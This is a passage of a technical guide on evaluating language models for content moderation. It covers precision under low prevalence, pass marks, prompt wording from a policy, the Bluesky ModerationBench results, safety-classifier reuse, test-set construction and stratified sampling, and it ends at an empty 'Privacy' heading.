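Some providers don't reveal raw scores. For OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini, Hu could get only a verdict and the model's rating of its own confidence from 1 to 10. In the six open models Hu tested, such ratings were better calibrated than the raw scores but worse at identifying likely errors. Bachar and colleagues, reviewing earlier studies, describe self-reported confidence as poorly calibrated and very sensitive to the prompt. In their own moderation tests, asking the model to reason step by step inflated its confidence.

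An operator can choose the threshold with the lowest total penalty on labelled posts instead of relying on probabilities. Bachar and colleagues compared thresholds between 0.35 and 0.70 on posts set aside for this choice, and fixed the best one before they scored the test set. This method can work with poorly calibrated scores, but the scores still have to roughly rank the verdicts by how likely they are to be wrong. When Hu gave the least confident half of the verdicts to human reviewers, the error rate on the rest fell from 17% to 8% for Gemma 2. For OLMo it was still 25%, although OLMo had one of the smallest calibration errors.

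### From the test set to live traffic

Published scores usually come from test sets with far more harmful content than a platform sees. *AI vs. Human Moderators* (Levi, Levi and colleagues, 2025) tested how well models identify videos that advertisers might want to avoid. Gemini 2.0 Flash had a precision of 0.84 and a recall of 0.98, but 823 of the 1,500 test videos (55%) were risky.

The false positive rate follows from these figures:

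1. The model caught 0.98 × 823, or about 807, risky videos.
2. These made up 84% of everything it flagged, so it flagged 807 / 0.84, or about 960, videos.
3. The other 153 or so were safe.
4. The false positive rate was therefore 153 / 677, or about 23%.

Now suppose the model keeps the same recall and false positive rate on 100,000 posts, of which 2.7% are harmful. It catches about 2,650 of the 2,700 harmful posts. It also flags about 22,000 of the 97,300 harmless ones. Precision is 2,650 / 24,700, or about 11%. The model now flags a quarter of all traffic, and eight out of nine flags are wrong. In general, with prevalence π,

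precision = (π × recall) / (π × recall + (1 − π) × false positive rate).

A ranking by F1 can change when precision is recalculated for live traffic. GPT-4o had a lower F1 than Gemini on these videos, 0.87 against 0.91, but its precision was 94% and its recall 83%. That implies a false positive rate of about 6% and a live precision of about 26%, more than double Gemini's. Even the precision of the study's professional reviewers would drop from 98% to about 53% if they had to review everything, because harmful videos are rare.

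The 11% is a reason for caution, but it is a poor forecast because the overall scores combine three categories with different error rates. Gemini's false positive rate works out at about 19% for drugs, alcohol and tobacco; 19% for death, injury and conflict; and 32% for children's content. Each category also has its own prevalence in live traffic, which could be well below 2.7%.

The safe videos may also have been much harder to classify than ordinary posts. The researchers drew 500 videos from each risk category, and the safe ones included borderline cases such as a lawn care company's video titled "grass dealer", which Gemini took for drug content. Most live posts aren't borderline. In the Bluesky study, the false positive rate varied widely with the type of post, even though the model and policy stayed the same. Majumdar and colleagues' figures for Gemini 3.5 give a rate of about 68% on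 posts that Bluesky had already moderated, 12% on unmoderated posts that resembled them, and 1.5% on random posts. The model flagged none of 1,000 posts from verified organisations.

If Gemini 2.0 Flash also had a false positive rate of 1.5% on ordinary posts, its live precision would be about 64% instead of 11%. An organisation has to label a random sample of its own traffic to find out where in that range the precision will fall.

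### Fixing the pass marks

A pass mark is a result the model must reach to move to the next stage. The team should write down and date the pass marks before anyone sees a score. Otherwise, a team that wants to launch can nearly always find some measure on which the model did well.

Regulators have so far left it to others to set numerical performance thresholds. In May 2026, Ofcom's *Accreditation for terrorism/CSEA content detection technology, Annex 10* (2026) proposed that a technology should need at least 80 points out of 100 for "performance metrics". The points grade the developer's evidence, so a score of 80 does not mean 80% accuracy. An assessor gives five points for a robust answer to a question, one for an answer with notable limitations and none for a missing or misleading one. The developer must report a false positive rate, but the draft sets no maximum. The British government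 published the final standards, *Minimum standards of accuracy in the detection of terrorism and CSEA content* (2026), in September.

One reason for this restraint, according to Ofcom's *Accreditation for terrorism/CSEA content detection technology, Annex 7* (2026), is that accreditation comes before anyone knows which service will use the technology, so suitability for a particular platform is a separate question. Ofcom also declined to require a fixed ratio of illegal to harmless test material, though it accepted that a test set would ideally be mostly harmless, like real traffic. The need for local pass marks will still grow, because Ofcom promises in *Online Safety* (2026), published in November, to consult next spring on using automatic detection against a broader range of harms.

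The cost rule supplies a minimum for precision. Flags prevent harm worth C_miss for each true positive and do damage worth C_wrong for each false positive. They do more good than harm only if

precision > C_wrong / (C_wrong + C_miss),

the same fraction as the threshold. With the costs above, removals for drug sales need a precision above 20% and removals for insults need one above 80%. At 11%, Gemini 2.0 Flash would fail both, and the platform would do better to remove nothing.

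Hu's results show why a comparison between models can't replace this check. Hu calculates a cost per post from prevalence, both error rates and the relative cost of a miss. When 5% of content or less is harmful, OLMo tends to have the lowest cost of the six models, although it misses 54% of harmful items. At 2.7% prevalence, with misses and false alarms weighted equally, OLMo's cost is 0.11 per post, compared with 0.027 for flagging nothing.

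Each category needs its own minimum scores because an average can hide a failure. In the video test, GPT-4o's overall recall was 0.83, but its recall was 0.92 in two categories and only 0.64 for death, injury and conflict. A platform that required only an overall recall of 0.80 would have passed a model that missed more than a third of the videos in that last category.

The model should also meet each mark at the worse end of the confidence interval, the range of true values that fit the result. Suppose the mark for recall is 80%. If the model finds 43 of 50 harmful posts, its recall is 86%, but the 95% interval runs from about 74% to 93%, so the model fails. If it finds 172 of 200, its recall is the same, but the interval starts at just over 80%, so it passes. On the random Bluesky posts, Gemini 3.5's recall of 0.67 was measured on only 27 harmful posts, so the interval runs from about 48%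 to 81%.

### Against the present system

An obvious standard is the performance of the organisation's current methods. *Reliable Decision from Multiple Subtasks through Threshold Optimization* (2022) suggests requiring automatic decisions to be at least as precise as those of human moderators, then catching as much harm as possible at that precision. Meta similarly promises to deploy only models that beat its current methods. It also says every model must meet "specific accuracy benchmarks", but it doesn't publish them.

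"Better" still needs a definition. On the 1,000 random Bluesky posts, switching from the platform's own system to Gemini 3.5 would catch about 15 more harmful posts but also flag about 15 more harmless ones. That is an improvement only if missing a harmful post is worse than wrongly flagging a harmless one.

Critics can fairly object that beating a poor system proves little. If reviewers miss half the harmful posts, a model that misses 45% does better but is still bad. Comparing error rates can also hide a change of scale. Reviewers who judge 10,000 reported posts a day and wrongly remove 5% of them make 500 mistakes. A model with a false positive rate of only 0.1% makes 10,000 if it checks ten million harmless posts. Users' rights also don't depend on how bad the old system was. SCL's *Ofcom’s Proactive Technology Measures*, a legal commentary, argues that it doesn't take many false positives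 to interfere disproportionately with freedom of expression.

However, rejecting every imperfect model leaves users with a system that is known to be worse. An organisation can use both standards, comparing the model with the present system to decide whether to use it at all, and applying the absolute minimum to decide whether it may act without a person. A model that beats the reviewers but misses the minimum can rank the queue or advise them. If the present system acts automatically and also misses the minimum, it should no longer act without a person either.

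The sample below uses the costs from the earlier table. Its precision thresholds for removal are well above the break-even points of 20% and 80%, because a system that barely breaks even is hardly worth running. Every number in the middle column applies to the unfavourable end of the 95% interval, and both systems judge the same posts.

| Decision | Absolute minimum | Against the present system |
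|---|---|---|
| Drug sales: rank the review queue | 90% of harmful posts fall in the part of the queue that reviewers reach | More harmful posts found per hour of review |
| Drug sales: remove the video | Precision 50%, recall 70% | Higher recall, with precision no more than 2 points lower |
| Insults: remove the post | Precision 90%, recall 30% | Precision at least equal to the reviewers' |
| Drug sales: disable the account | 99% of flagged accounts are real sellers | Fewer wrongful bans in total |
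| Self-harm instructions: block the AI output | Recall 95%, false positive rate at most 1% | Higher recall, with no more harmless answers blocked |

For some marks, a team will have too little data to show that the model meets them. To show that 99% of flagged accounts are real sellers, a team needs roughly 300 to 400 flagged accounts with no mistakes among them. If a small platform doesn't have that many, a person should confirm every ban. If a result falls just short, the team can label more posts and run a new test on them, but it shouldn't lower the mark or keep adjusting the prompt against the same test set until the model passes.

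## Turning the written policy into instructions and choosing a model

How the organisation words its policy in the prompt affects whether a model reaches its pass marks. A policy written for people usually needs changes first. For example, if it says the platform "generally" removes posts glorifying drug use, a moderator can ask a colleague whether an unusual post is an exception, but a model has only the prompt and what it learned in training.

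### From rulebook to prompt

A few wrong labels among thousands do little damage to an older classifier, but *Policy-as-Prompt* (Palla, Redondo García and colleagues, 2025) points out that one badly worded sentence in a prompt can affect every verdict.

OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) recommends building the prompt from four parts. The guide accompanies an open, text-only model that OpenAI trained to apply whatever policy a customer supplies, but most of the advice would suit other models. For the drug sales rule, the parts might look like this:

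| Part | Possible wording for drug sales |
|---|---|
| Instruction | Decide whether the post offers drugs for sale. Return 1, 0 or "review" and nothing else. |
| Definitions | An offer includes prices, coded menus and invitations to message the seller. |
| Criteria | Violates: any offer of illegal or prescription drugs. Allowed: news, disposal advice, recovery stories. |
| Examples | Bags of tablets with "weekend menu, message me": 1. The same tablets with "what to hand in at your chemist": 0. |

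OpenAI tells writers to avoid "generally" and "usually", to state which rule takes precedence when two conflict, and to provide a way to escalate unclear cases. It also suggests including four to six borderline examples, some violating and some allowed.

The model may need facts from outside the post. The sample prompt in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025) includes the account's name, biography, stated country, follower count and recent posts. A photo of tablets captioned "Message me" is more suspicious if the account's last five posts also showed tablets.

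Policies of roughly 300 to 450 words (400 to 600 tokens, the word fragments that a model processes) worked best in OpenAI's early tests. The model gave reasonable results with about 10,000 tokens, but its accuracy fell slightly as OpenAI added more policies to the same prompt. An operator with rules as long as Meta's would have to condense them or check each section separately.

Palla and colleagues' experiment suggests that wordiness in a policy does more harm than length itself. They gave GPT-4o-mini 2,115 playlist requests from a music platform and rewrote the policy in several styles without changing its meaning. A version with headings and bullet points scored highest, and a wordy one scored lowest. Adding information to the policy, such as further facts and examples, raised average accuracy, though unevenly across categories.

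Two of the rewrites, one with altered punctuation and one with shorter phrasing, had the same accuracy, 79%, but gave different verdicts on some requests. The choice between them therefore affects which users get flagged, and a team that compares only averages would miss this.

In *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT*, Neumann, Turk and colleagues (2026) argue that prompts alone can't govern moderation. The model developer's instructions take priority over a platform's rules, and users can write posts designed to manipulate the model. Neumann and colleagues would let models assist human decisions but not replace them. They ran no experiment, so the paper doesn't show how often prompts fail on real posts.

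### The Bluesky test

Majumdar and colleagues measured this on ModerationBench, a collection of 4,000 Bluesky posts from 2025 in four equal sets:

| Set | How the researchers chose the posts | Harmful, according to annotators |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Drawn evenly from the public feed, March to December | 2.7% |
| Moderated | Already labelled by Bluesky, balanced across nine kinds of label | 83.7% |
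| Near-moderated | Unlabelled, but the most similar to the moderated posts | 34.6% |
| Safe | From verified organisations such as news media and universities | 0% |

Two authors labelled every post independently, after a pilot of 100 posts that helped them write a shared codebook. They disagreed on 31 of the random posts, settled 21 by discussion and left ten to a third author, who also settled 120 disputes in the near-moderated set and 163 in the moderated set. Most of the disputes concerned rudeness, intolerance or threats.

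None of the annotators was an expert moderator. They judged each post without seeing the surrounding conversation or linked pages, so an insult between friends could look like abuse. The posts contained text and images but no video or audio, so the results can't show how a model would handle the tablets video.

These are the results on random posts with the full policy in the prompt. The counts are worked back from the published scores:

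| System | Harmful posts found | Harmless posts flagged | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 16 of 24 | 13 | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Gemma 4 | 16 of 24 | 22 | 0.42 | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 15 of 24 | 19 | 0.44 | 0.62 | 0.52 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 14 of 24 | 31 | 0.31 | 0.58 | 0.41 |
| Bluesky's own system | 3 of 24 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.12 | 0.22 |

The paper gives the harmful share of random posts as 2.7% in one place and 2.4% in another, and the recall figures fit 24 harmful posts better than 27. With so few harmful posts, catching one more raises recall by about four percentage points. Bluesky's system had perfect precision, but it flagged only about three posts.

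Bluesky's recall is low partly by choice. Human moderators handle rudeness, intolerance and threats, but its software labels sexual and graphic images only when an outside classifier's score reaches a high threshold, such as 0.96 for self-harm.

GPT-5.6 scored below Gemma 4, an open-weight model that anyone can download and run. GPT-5.6 found two fewer harmful posts and flagged about nine more harmless ones. On the near-moderated set, GPT-5.6 had an F1 of 0.79 and Gemma had 0.81. The researchers don't explain why GPT-5.6 scored lower. They tested only the Terra version at its default reasoning level, and another version or prompt might do better. The ranking could also change with another thousand posts.

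Past removals are easy to collect, but they are a poor basis for choosing a model. The other three models matched Gemini's 0.92 on moderated posts, so a team that tested only on its past removals would see no difference between the four. On random traffic, their F1 ranged from 0.41 to 0.60.

Google and OpenAI have since released newer models, so the rankings are out of date, but harmful posts will be just as rare among the posts the new models review.

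### Rules or past decisions

The researchers supplied Bluesky's policy in layers. The label definitions took up 242 words. The community guidelines, which explain the reasons for the rules, added 1,574 words, and the detailed rules and exceptions added 1,198.

Models given only the definitions flagged far more random posts than the annotators did. The detailed rules roughly halved the number of flags and raised F1 by up to 25%. For example, the definition of rudeness covers crude language and disrespectful comments, but the detailed rules allow crude language that doesn't attack a person or group. Without that exception, a model may flag someone for swearing about a late train. The guidelines also helped, especially with Qwen models, but less consistently.

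Gemma gave the same verdict on 95% of random posts whichever layers the prompt contained, and Qwen 3.5 did so on 96%. Verdicts on the other 4–5% changed, which amounts to 40 or 50 posts per thousand, about twice the number of harmful posts. Neumann and colleagues are therefore right to ask for sensitivity tests, even though the models mostly followed the policy consistently.

The researchers also tried replacing the detailed rules with Bluesky's past decisions. The prompt then contained the label definitions, ten example posts for each kind of harm and ten safe posts. They tested randomly chosen examples, the most typical posts for each label, and the posts most similar to the one under review.

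Typical examples worked best. With them, Gemini and GPT-5.6 did about as well as with written rules (F1 of 0.59 against 0.60 for Gemini, and 0.42 against 0.41 for GPT-5.6), but Gemma did worse (0.47 against 0.52). Examples can match rules because both show where Bluesky draws the line, which the definitions don't. Examples can also pass on Bluesky's mistakes, since the annotators judged about a sixth of the moderated posts harmless.

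Each request now included about a hundred extra posts as examples, many with images, and providers charge for everything the model processes. The cost of checking the 4,000 posts rose from $41 to $113 with Gemini and from $63 to $2,001 with GPT-5.6. Gemma ran more than six times slower, partly because the researchers had to split each check into three requests to fit the examples.

Using the most similar examples gave the worst results, with an average false positive rate across ten models of 28.7% on random posts, compared with 13.6% for typical examples. Wrongful flags for rudeness rose from 523 to 1,247. The researchers suspect that several models matched superficial words and images instead of applying the category. Explicit examples can also trigger a provider's own filter. Google's system refused up to 0.7% of the moderated posts when the prompt contained rules, but 11.4% in the tests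 with examples.

The study tested large sets of past decisions as a replacement for detailed rules, so none of this is evidence against adding a handful of boundary cases to the rules, as OpenAI recommends.

Even with rules alone, Gemini cost about one cent per post. At ten million posts a day, that would be roughly $100,000 daily, which is a strong reason to screen posts with a cheap filter first. Gemma ran on a single graphics processor and processed about 49 posts with text and images per minute, or 70,000 a day.

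### Where models disagree

Gemma and Qwen usually chose the same label. Their agreement on moderated posts was 0.78 by Gwet's AC1, which, like kappa, corrects for chance agreement but is less sensitive to how common each label is. When they disagreed, Qwen often labelled posts as pornography that Gemma labelled as sexually suggestive, and let through posts that Gemma labelled as rude.

One post read "Punching nazis should be as American as baseball and apple pie". Gemma labelled it a threat because it promoted violence, while Qwen treated it as political opinion, which the policy allows. Two of the researchers judged which model had made the better decision in each disagreement, but they agreed poorly with each other (kappa = 0.27). When one model chose "rude" and the other "safe", the two researchers preferred the same decision only 40% of the time.

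Many of these disputes therefore come from the policy rather than a weak model, so the policy team can find where the policy is unclear by running two models on a draft prompt.

The researchers also asked the models to quote the rules behind their verdicts. Gemma and Qwen each left about half of the policy's 177 rules uncited. The models supplied the quotations after giving their verdicts, so an uncited rule may still have influenced a verdict. If a team wants to shorten the policy to save money, it is safer to test whether removing a rule changes any verdicts than to delete every uncited rule.

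### Reusing a safety classifier

A company that already checks its chatbot with a safety classifier may want to use the same tool on users' posts. Majumdar and colleagues tested two such classifiers on the random posts, alongside general-purpose models from the same families:

| Model | Policy supplied | Posts flagged | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | Its own categories | 11.5% | 0.09 | 0.42 | 0.14 |
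| Llama Guard 4 | Bluesky's | 7.5% | 0.16 | 0.50 | 0.24 |
| Llama 4 Scout (general) | Bluesky's | 6.7% | 0.30 | 0.83 | 0.44 |
| Shieldstral | Bluesky's | 34.2% | 0.07 | 0.96 | 0.13 |
| Mistral (general) | Bluesky's | 9.7% | 0.22 | 0.88 | 0.35 |

Meta trained Llama Guard on a fixed list of harms. Adding Bluesky's policy to the prompt improved its results, but it still missed many personal insults and non-explicit nude images that the policy defines as violations. Llama 4 Scout, the general-purpose model that Llama Guard is based on, did much better with the same policy.

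Ant Group's *SingGuard* (2026) suggests that a classifier trained under fixed rules learns to link surface patterns to labels, so a new rule in the prompt may have little effect. Ant Group trained its own classifier on the same content under different rules, changing the correct label whenever the rule changed. Under changing rules, this classifier still got about a quarter of the cases wrong (accuracy 0.74), but it did better than Qwen3-VL-8B, a general model (0.65).

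Shieldstral's developers also trained it to follow the customer's policy. Calvi, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues (2026) report in *Shieldstral* that the model averaged an F1 of 83.8% on multimodal safety benchmarks, the best of the models they compared. On random Bluesky posts, the model's F1 was 13%, because it flagged a third of them.

The way Majumdar and colleagues ran Shieldstral may be partly responsible. They asked it ten questions about each post, one for each kind of harm, and counted the post as flagged if any score reached the default threshold of 0.5. If each question independently had a 4% false alarm rate, a harmless post would have a 34% chance of being flagged (1 − 0.96¹⁰). A higher threshold might have helped, but they tested only the default. The comparison with Mistral is also unequal, since Shieldstral has 3 billion parameters and the Mistral model they list has 24 billion.

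Specialised training can help a model apply a written policy. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) reports that the company's small policy-following models beat the general gpt-5-thinking on an internal text test, where an answer counted only if it was right under every policy supplied. On ToxicChat, a public benchmark of chatbot queries, gpt-5-thinking was slightly better. OpenAI also found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of well-labelled examples can still outperform a model that works from the written policy. A platform with a stable policy and a large archive of reliable decisions should include a trained classifier among its candidates.

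The source of the test data matters in such comparisons. In *A Multi-Perspective Benchmark and Moderation Model for Evaluating Safety and Adversarial Robustness*, Machlovi, Saleki and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier that had a macro F1 (the average of the F1 for each class) of 0.83 on prompts, against 0.64 for OpenAI's moderation model and 0.61 for Llama Guard. But their classifier had an advantage because it was trained on data from the same collection as the test data.

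There is less evidence on the reverse case, using a moderator of posts to check AI outputs. Machlovi and colleagues found that OpenAI's moderation model, which the company offers for both jobs, scored below 0.60 on AI responses. *Watching the AI Watchdogs* (2025) found serious robustness problems in four commercial text classifiers that also serve both purposes.

AI-generated images can pose problems that ordinary posts rarely do. *Hate in Plain Sight* (2025) tested six image moderation classifiers on 1,571 pictures in which an image generator had hidden hateful messages as optical illusions. The classifiers detected only 21% of the hidden hate speech and 25% of the hidden hate symbols. None of these studies tested whether a model that moderates posts well also moderates AI outputs well under the same policy. Until one does, an organisation should test a model separately on posts and on AI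 outputs.

A classifier's false positive rate can vary widely between types of harmless content. NVIDIA ran its Nemotron 3.5 classifier on three general benchmarks whose contents it assumed to be safe. The false positive rate was 0.1% on AI2D, a set of science diagrams, and 5.8% on DocVQA, a set of scanned documents. A service that hosts scanned letters could get dozens of times more false positives than one that hosts diagrams.

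### Tune on one set, test once on another

A team that adjusts a prompt until it scores well on a set of posts can no longer use those posts to predict how it will do on new ones. It therefore needs a development set for writing the prompt and a separate test set for the final measurement. The procedure has five steps:

1. Split the labelled posts before anyone drafts a prompt, and restrict access to the test set. Any examples in the prompt must come from outside the test set.
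2. Draft the prompt from the policy and run it with several models on the development set. Read the errors and correct the wording, or ask the policy team to fill the gap.
3. Rephrase and reorder the best prompt without changing its meaning, and count how many verdicts change. If two prompts score about the same, choose the more stable one.
4. Freeze the whole configuration: the exact model version, prompt, reasoning level, number of video frames, threshold and the software that interprets the answer.
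5. Run the frozen system once on the test set and compare the result with the pass marks.

Majumdar and colleagues took some of these precautions. They kept test posts out of their examples and used separate data to choose settings such as the limit on reasoning length. Calvi and colleagues went further in Shieldstral's synthetic test of unfamiliar policies. They compared versions of the model on a validation set, then used different language models and starting texts to create the final test.

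Suppose a team tries 20 prompts on the test set and keeps the best. The team requires 85% recall on 100 harmful posts, but each prompt's true recall is only 80%. Each prompt has about a 13% chance of reaching 85% by luck. If the prompts' errors are independent, the chance that at least one of the 20 does so is 1 − 0.87²⁰, or about 94%, so the team will very likely accept a prompt that isn't good enough.

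The expected size of the error depends on the number of attempts and the number of harmful posts. With a true recall of 80%, the best measured result will on average be:

| Harmful posts in the test | One prompt | Best of 5 | Best of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 80% | 89% | 94% |
| 100 | 80% | 85% | 87% |
| 400 | 80% | 82% | 84% |

Real prompts share many errors, which reduces the inflation but doesn't eliminate it. Scores on the development set are also inflated, so the winning prompt's score there is usually too high. The test set corrects this only if the team chooses the winner before using it.

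The result applies to the frozen configuration and may not hold after an update. Machlovi and colleagues therefore name the exact version of OpenAI's model they tested, omni-moderation-2024-09-26. A provider can withdraw such a version, but an organisation that runs an open-weight model can keep the same copy indefinitely. Palla and colleagues recommend logging every prompt change and the reason for it, including changes to punctuation and layout. If the prompt or the model changes, the organisation should repeat the final test on posts not used for tuning.

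## Drawing a test set from the organisation's own content

A team that fills its development and test sets only from the archive of past removals, which is the quickest way, will probably overestimate the new model's performance and will certainly overestimate the present system's.

Suppose 1,000 harmful posts appear in a month and the present system catches 120 of them, the same share that Bluesky's system caught in Majumdar and colleagues' random sample. The new model finds 114 of those 120 posts and 528 of the other 880, so its true recall is 64%. A test set made of past removals leaves out the 880 posts that the present system missed. On that set, the new model's recall is 95% and the present system's is 100%, as Bluesky's was on the posts it had already labelled.

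Keyword searches cause a similar bias. In *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection*, Rahman, Murthy and colleagues (2021) point out that many datasets contain only tweets with words from a list. Hateful tweets without a listed word are left out, so missing them doesn't lower a model's score. When the researchers collected tweets without a word list, existing detection models did far worse on them.

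User reports also miss some violating content. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Pinterest, notes that some users don't report content they were looking for. Someone who wants to buy pills, for example, has no reason to report the seller.

### What each part of the set measures

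A test set needs several parts because no single sample can measure everything the pass marks cover. ModerationBench's four sets follow roughly this plan:

| Part | Examples for the drug sales rule | What it measures | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random live posts | Any new video from the past three months | Precision, recall and false positive rate in practice | Few harmful posts |
| Known violations | Confirmed sales, including rare kinds | Recall in rare categories | Only harm that someone has already found |
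| Near misses | Videos still online that resemble removed ones | Coverage beyond the present system | Results depend on how the team searched |
| Ordinary and protected speech | News, medical advice, recovery stories, warnings about dealers | Wrongful flags | No information about missed harm |

The team should report a separate score for each part of the test set, because a pooled score depends on how many posts the team happened to put in each part.

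To find near misses, Majumdar and colleagues converted 40 million Bluesky posts into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that place similar posts close together. For each moderated post, they took the nearest post that Bluesky had not labelled. About 35% of these were harmful, so the search was efficient, but it could only find harm that resembled what Bluesky had already caught.

Rahman and colleagues trained five kinds of classifier on five older datasets and ran them all on a large random collection of tweets. They pooled every tweet that at least one classifier scored above a threshold, then drew a random sample from the pool to label. About 14% of the labelled tweets were hateful, compared with an estimated rate of under 3% on Twitter. A platform could build a similar pool with its old classifier and two or three language models. The pool would still lack any harmful content that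 all of them missed, so the platform would also need a random sample of all its content.

The protected speech should include hard cases. None of the four leading models in the Bluesky study flagged any post from the verified organisations when given the full policy, so that set couldn't show which of them was least likely to flag protected speech. In *HateDay*, Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024) read the harmless tweets that hate speech detectors had scored highest. Many mentioned someone else's hate speech, as in a tweet asking whether a political scientist had called Ukrainians "subhumans". For drug sales, similar cases would be a nurse explaining a dose, a charity warning about contaminated pills or a journalist showing a dealer's price list.

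### How many posts an estimate of recall needs

The uncertainty in a recall estimate depends on the number of harmful posts in the sample, not the sample's total size. Gemini 3.5's recall of 0.67 on random Bluesky posts was calculated from about 24 harmful posts, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 0.47 to 0.82. The model may therefore miss anywhere from about 18% to 53% of harmful posts.

To estimate a recall *r* to within a margin *d*, a team needs about

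*n* = 1.96² × *r*(1 − *r*) / *d*²

harmful posts. With *r* = 0.67 and *d* = 0.05, that is about 340. At 2.7% prevalence, the team would have to label some 12,600 random posts to find them. If two people label every post and each takes a minute, the work takes 420 hours.

Rarer harms require labelling far more posts. Tonneau and colleagues found that hate speech made up 0.7% of tweets on average. At that rate, an organisation would need to label about 49,000 posts. For a category that makes up 0.1% of posts, it would need to label 340,000.

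Precision takes less labelling to measure, because the team can run the model on more traffic and label only a sample of the posts it flags.

### Stratified sampling and its weights

A team can reduce the labelling by looking harder where harm is likely. In stratified sampling, it divides all the posts into groups, called strata, and labels a different share of each. An older classifier's risk score is enough to form the groups. Here is an invented month with a million posts:

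| Risk score | Posts | Labelled | Posts that each labelled one represents | Harmful posts found | Of these, flagged by the new model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 20,000 | 750 | 26.7 | 450 | 405 |
| Middle | 80,000 | 1,750 | 45.7 | 210 | 126 |
| Low | 900,000 | 5,000 | 180 | 30 | 8 |

The figures in the fourth column are the weights. Multiplying the harmful posts by their weights gives 12,000 + 9,600 + 5,400, or 27,000 in the whole month. The same calculation for the harmful posts the model flagged gives 10,800 + 5,760 + 1,440, or 18,000. Recall is therefore 18,000 / 27,000, or 67%, plus or minus about five percentage points. The team has labelled 7,500 posts instead of 12,600.

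Without the weights, recall would come out at 539 / 690, or 78%. The model would then appear to meet the 70% minimum for removing drug sales in the earlier sample table, although its true recall is below 70%. Recall is overstated because the sample over-represents high-scoring posts, which are also easy for the new model to classify. Prevalence would come out at 9.2% instead of 2.7%. Precision would also be wrong, since each false alarm in the low group would count once instead of 180 times.

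Another mistake is to calculate recall in each group and average the results by group size. That gives 31% here, because the low group has 90% of the posts but only a fifth of the harm. The weights should be applied to individual posts before any score is calculated.

The group with the least harm gets two thirds of the labels because each harmful post found there represents 180 others, so a chance difference of one or two has a large effect on the estimate. In *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023) recommend labelling a small pilot sample in each group, then dividing the remaining labels in proportion to the group's size times the standard deviation of its labels. When they estimated how common personal attacks were among comments still visible in six Reddit communities, their method needed 15% to 42% fewer labels than random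 sampling for the same accuracy.

*An AI-powered Tool for Central Bank Business Liaisons* (2025) used stratified sampling to test a model that finds paragraphs about wages, a task outside content moderation. The paper reports that the spread of recall estimates fell from 0.034 with random sampling to 0.014 with stratified sampling.

The older classifier doesn't have to be accurate or fair. As Wei and colleagues explain, a poor classifier makes the sampling less efficient but can't bias the estimate, because people still label the posts and every post has a known chance of selection. Posts without a score also need a chance of selection, so Pinterest gives them the day's median score to keep new content in the sample.

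Pinterest draws posts with a probability proportional to their views times their risk score, then weights the sampled posts to correct for that probability. Over a year, its samples contained 6 to 11 times as many violations as samples based on views alone. But a team can favour risky posts too much. In Dobi and colleagues' simulation, using the risk score narrowed the confidence interval by about 46%, but using its fourth power made the interval 2.9 times as wide as the plain score did, because the few harmful posts with low scores carried such large weights that they dominated the result.

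Pinterest's figures are based on views, which can give very different results from counting posts. If nine harmful posts have 100 views each and a tenth has 10,000, a model that misses only the tenth has a recall of 90% by posts and 8% by views. The team should specify whether its pass marks are based on posts or views.

A small sample of low-risk posts can also contain no misses even when the whole group does. *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* (2012), a study of document searches, shows that estimated recall is exactly 1 when a sample of the documents a search left out contains no relevant ones. In the example above, finding no harmful posts among 1,000 from the low group would still be consistent with a rate of 0.3%, or 2,700 harmful posts in the whole group.

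### Keeping the test posts new to the model

A random split between development and test sets can put nearly identical posts in both. For example, a dealer may upload the same video ten times with slightly different captions. If the team has tuned its prompt on four of those posts, testing on the other six measures little more than how well the prompt fits that dealer's posts.

In an extreme case described by Rahman and colleagues, one user had written 96% of the racist tweets in a well-known hate speech dataset, and another had written 44% of the sexist ones. A classifier trained on part of that dataset could score well on the rest by recognising those two users' habits.

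The remedy is to put all of an account's posts in the same set, and to keep near-copies together even if different accounts posted them. The team also has to allow for prolific accounts in its confidence intervals. Fifty posts from one seller contain much less information than fifty from different sellers, so the usual formula makes the interval too narrow. Resampling whole accounts gives a more accurate interval.

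The test posts should also be more recent than the development posts, because sellers change their code words and the model will have to judge future content. A few months of posts are better than a single day, which one news event can dominate. If traffic grew over those months and the team takes equal numbers from each, as Majumdar and colleagues did, the earlier months are overrepresented and the team needs to correct for this with weights.

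A model may also have seen a public benchmark's posts, and perhaps their labels, during training. Its score could then partly reflect memory, and model developers rarely publish enough about their training data to rule this out. However, a much lower score on real traffic does not prove memorisation. Tonneau and colleagues tested models from 2024 and found an average area under the precision-recall curve of 87% on HateCheck, a public set of sentences written to test hate speech detectors, compared with 9% on random tweets. Most of HateCheck's sentences are hateful, and this measure falls when harm is rare, so some drop would occur even without memorisation.

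An organisation can use public benchmarks to rule out weak candidates early. For the final test, it should use posts published after the model's training data ended and keep its labels private. If the model runs on a provider's servers, the contract should forbid the provider from keeping the test posts or training on them.

### Small languages

A random sample contains few posts in languages that are rare on the platform. If 0.5% of posts are in Welsh, a random sample of 12,600 contains about 63 Welsh posts, of which perhaps two are harmful. Multilingual datasets can also have few examples in some languages. The 1,500 videos of Levi and colleagues cover a dozen languages, but only about 87 are in German, spread over three risk categories.

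Treating each language as its own stratum lets an organisation sample less common languages more heavily, then weight the overall result to restore each language's true share. Tonneau and colleagues labelled 20,000 tweets for each of eight languages. They also labelled 20,000 from each of four countries where English is the main language on Twitter, since users of the same language can post very different things. Hate speech made up 1.7% of the Indian tweets, much of it about religion, and 0.2% of the Kenyan ones.

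If 0.2% of tweets are hateful, 20,000 tweets contain only about 40 hateful ones, enough to estimate a recall of 67% to within about 15 points. A risk score can help find more, but classifiers are often weaker in small languages, so low-scoring posts in those languages need a larger share of the labels. If the team still can't find enough harmful posts in a language, it should leave that language out of the statement of the decision and keep using human reviewers for it.

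### Privacy

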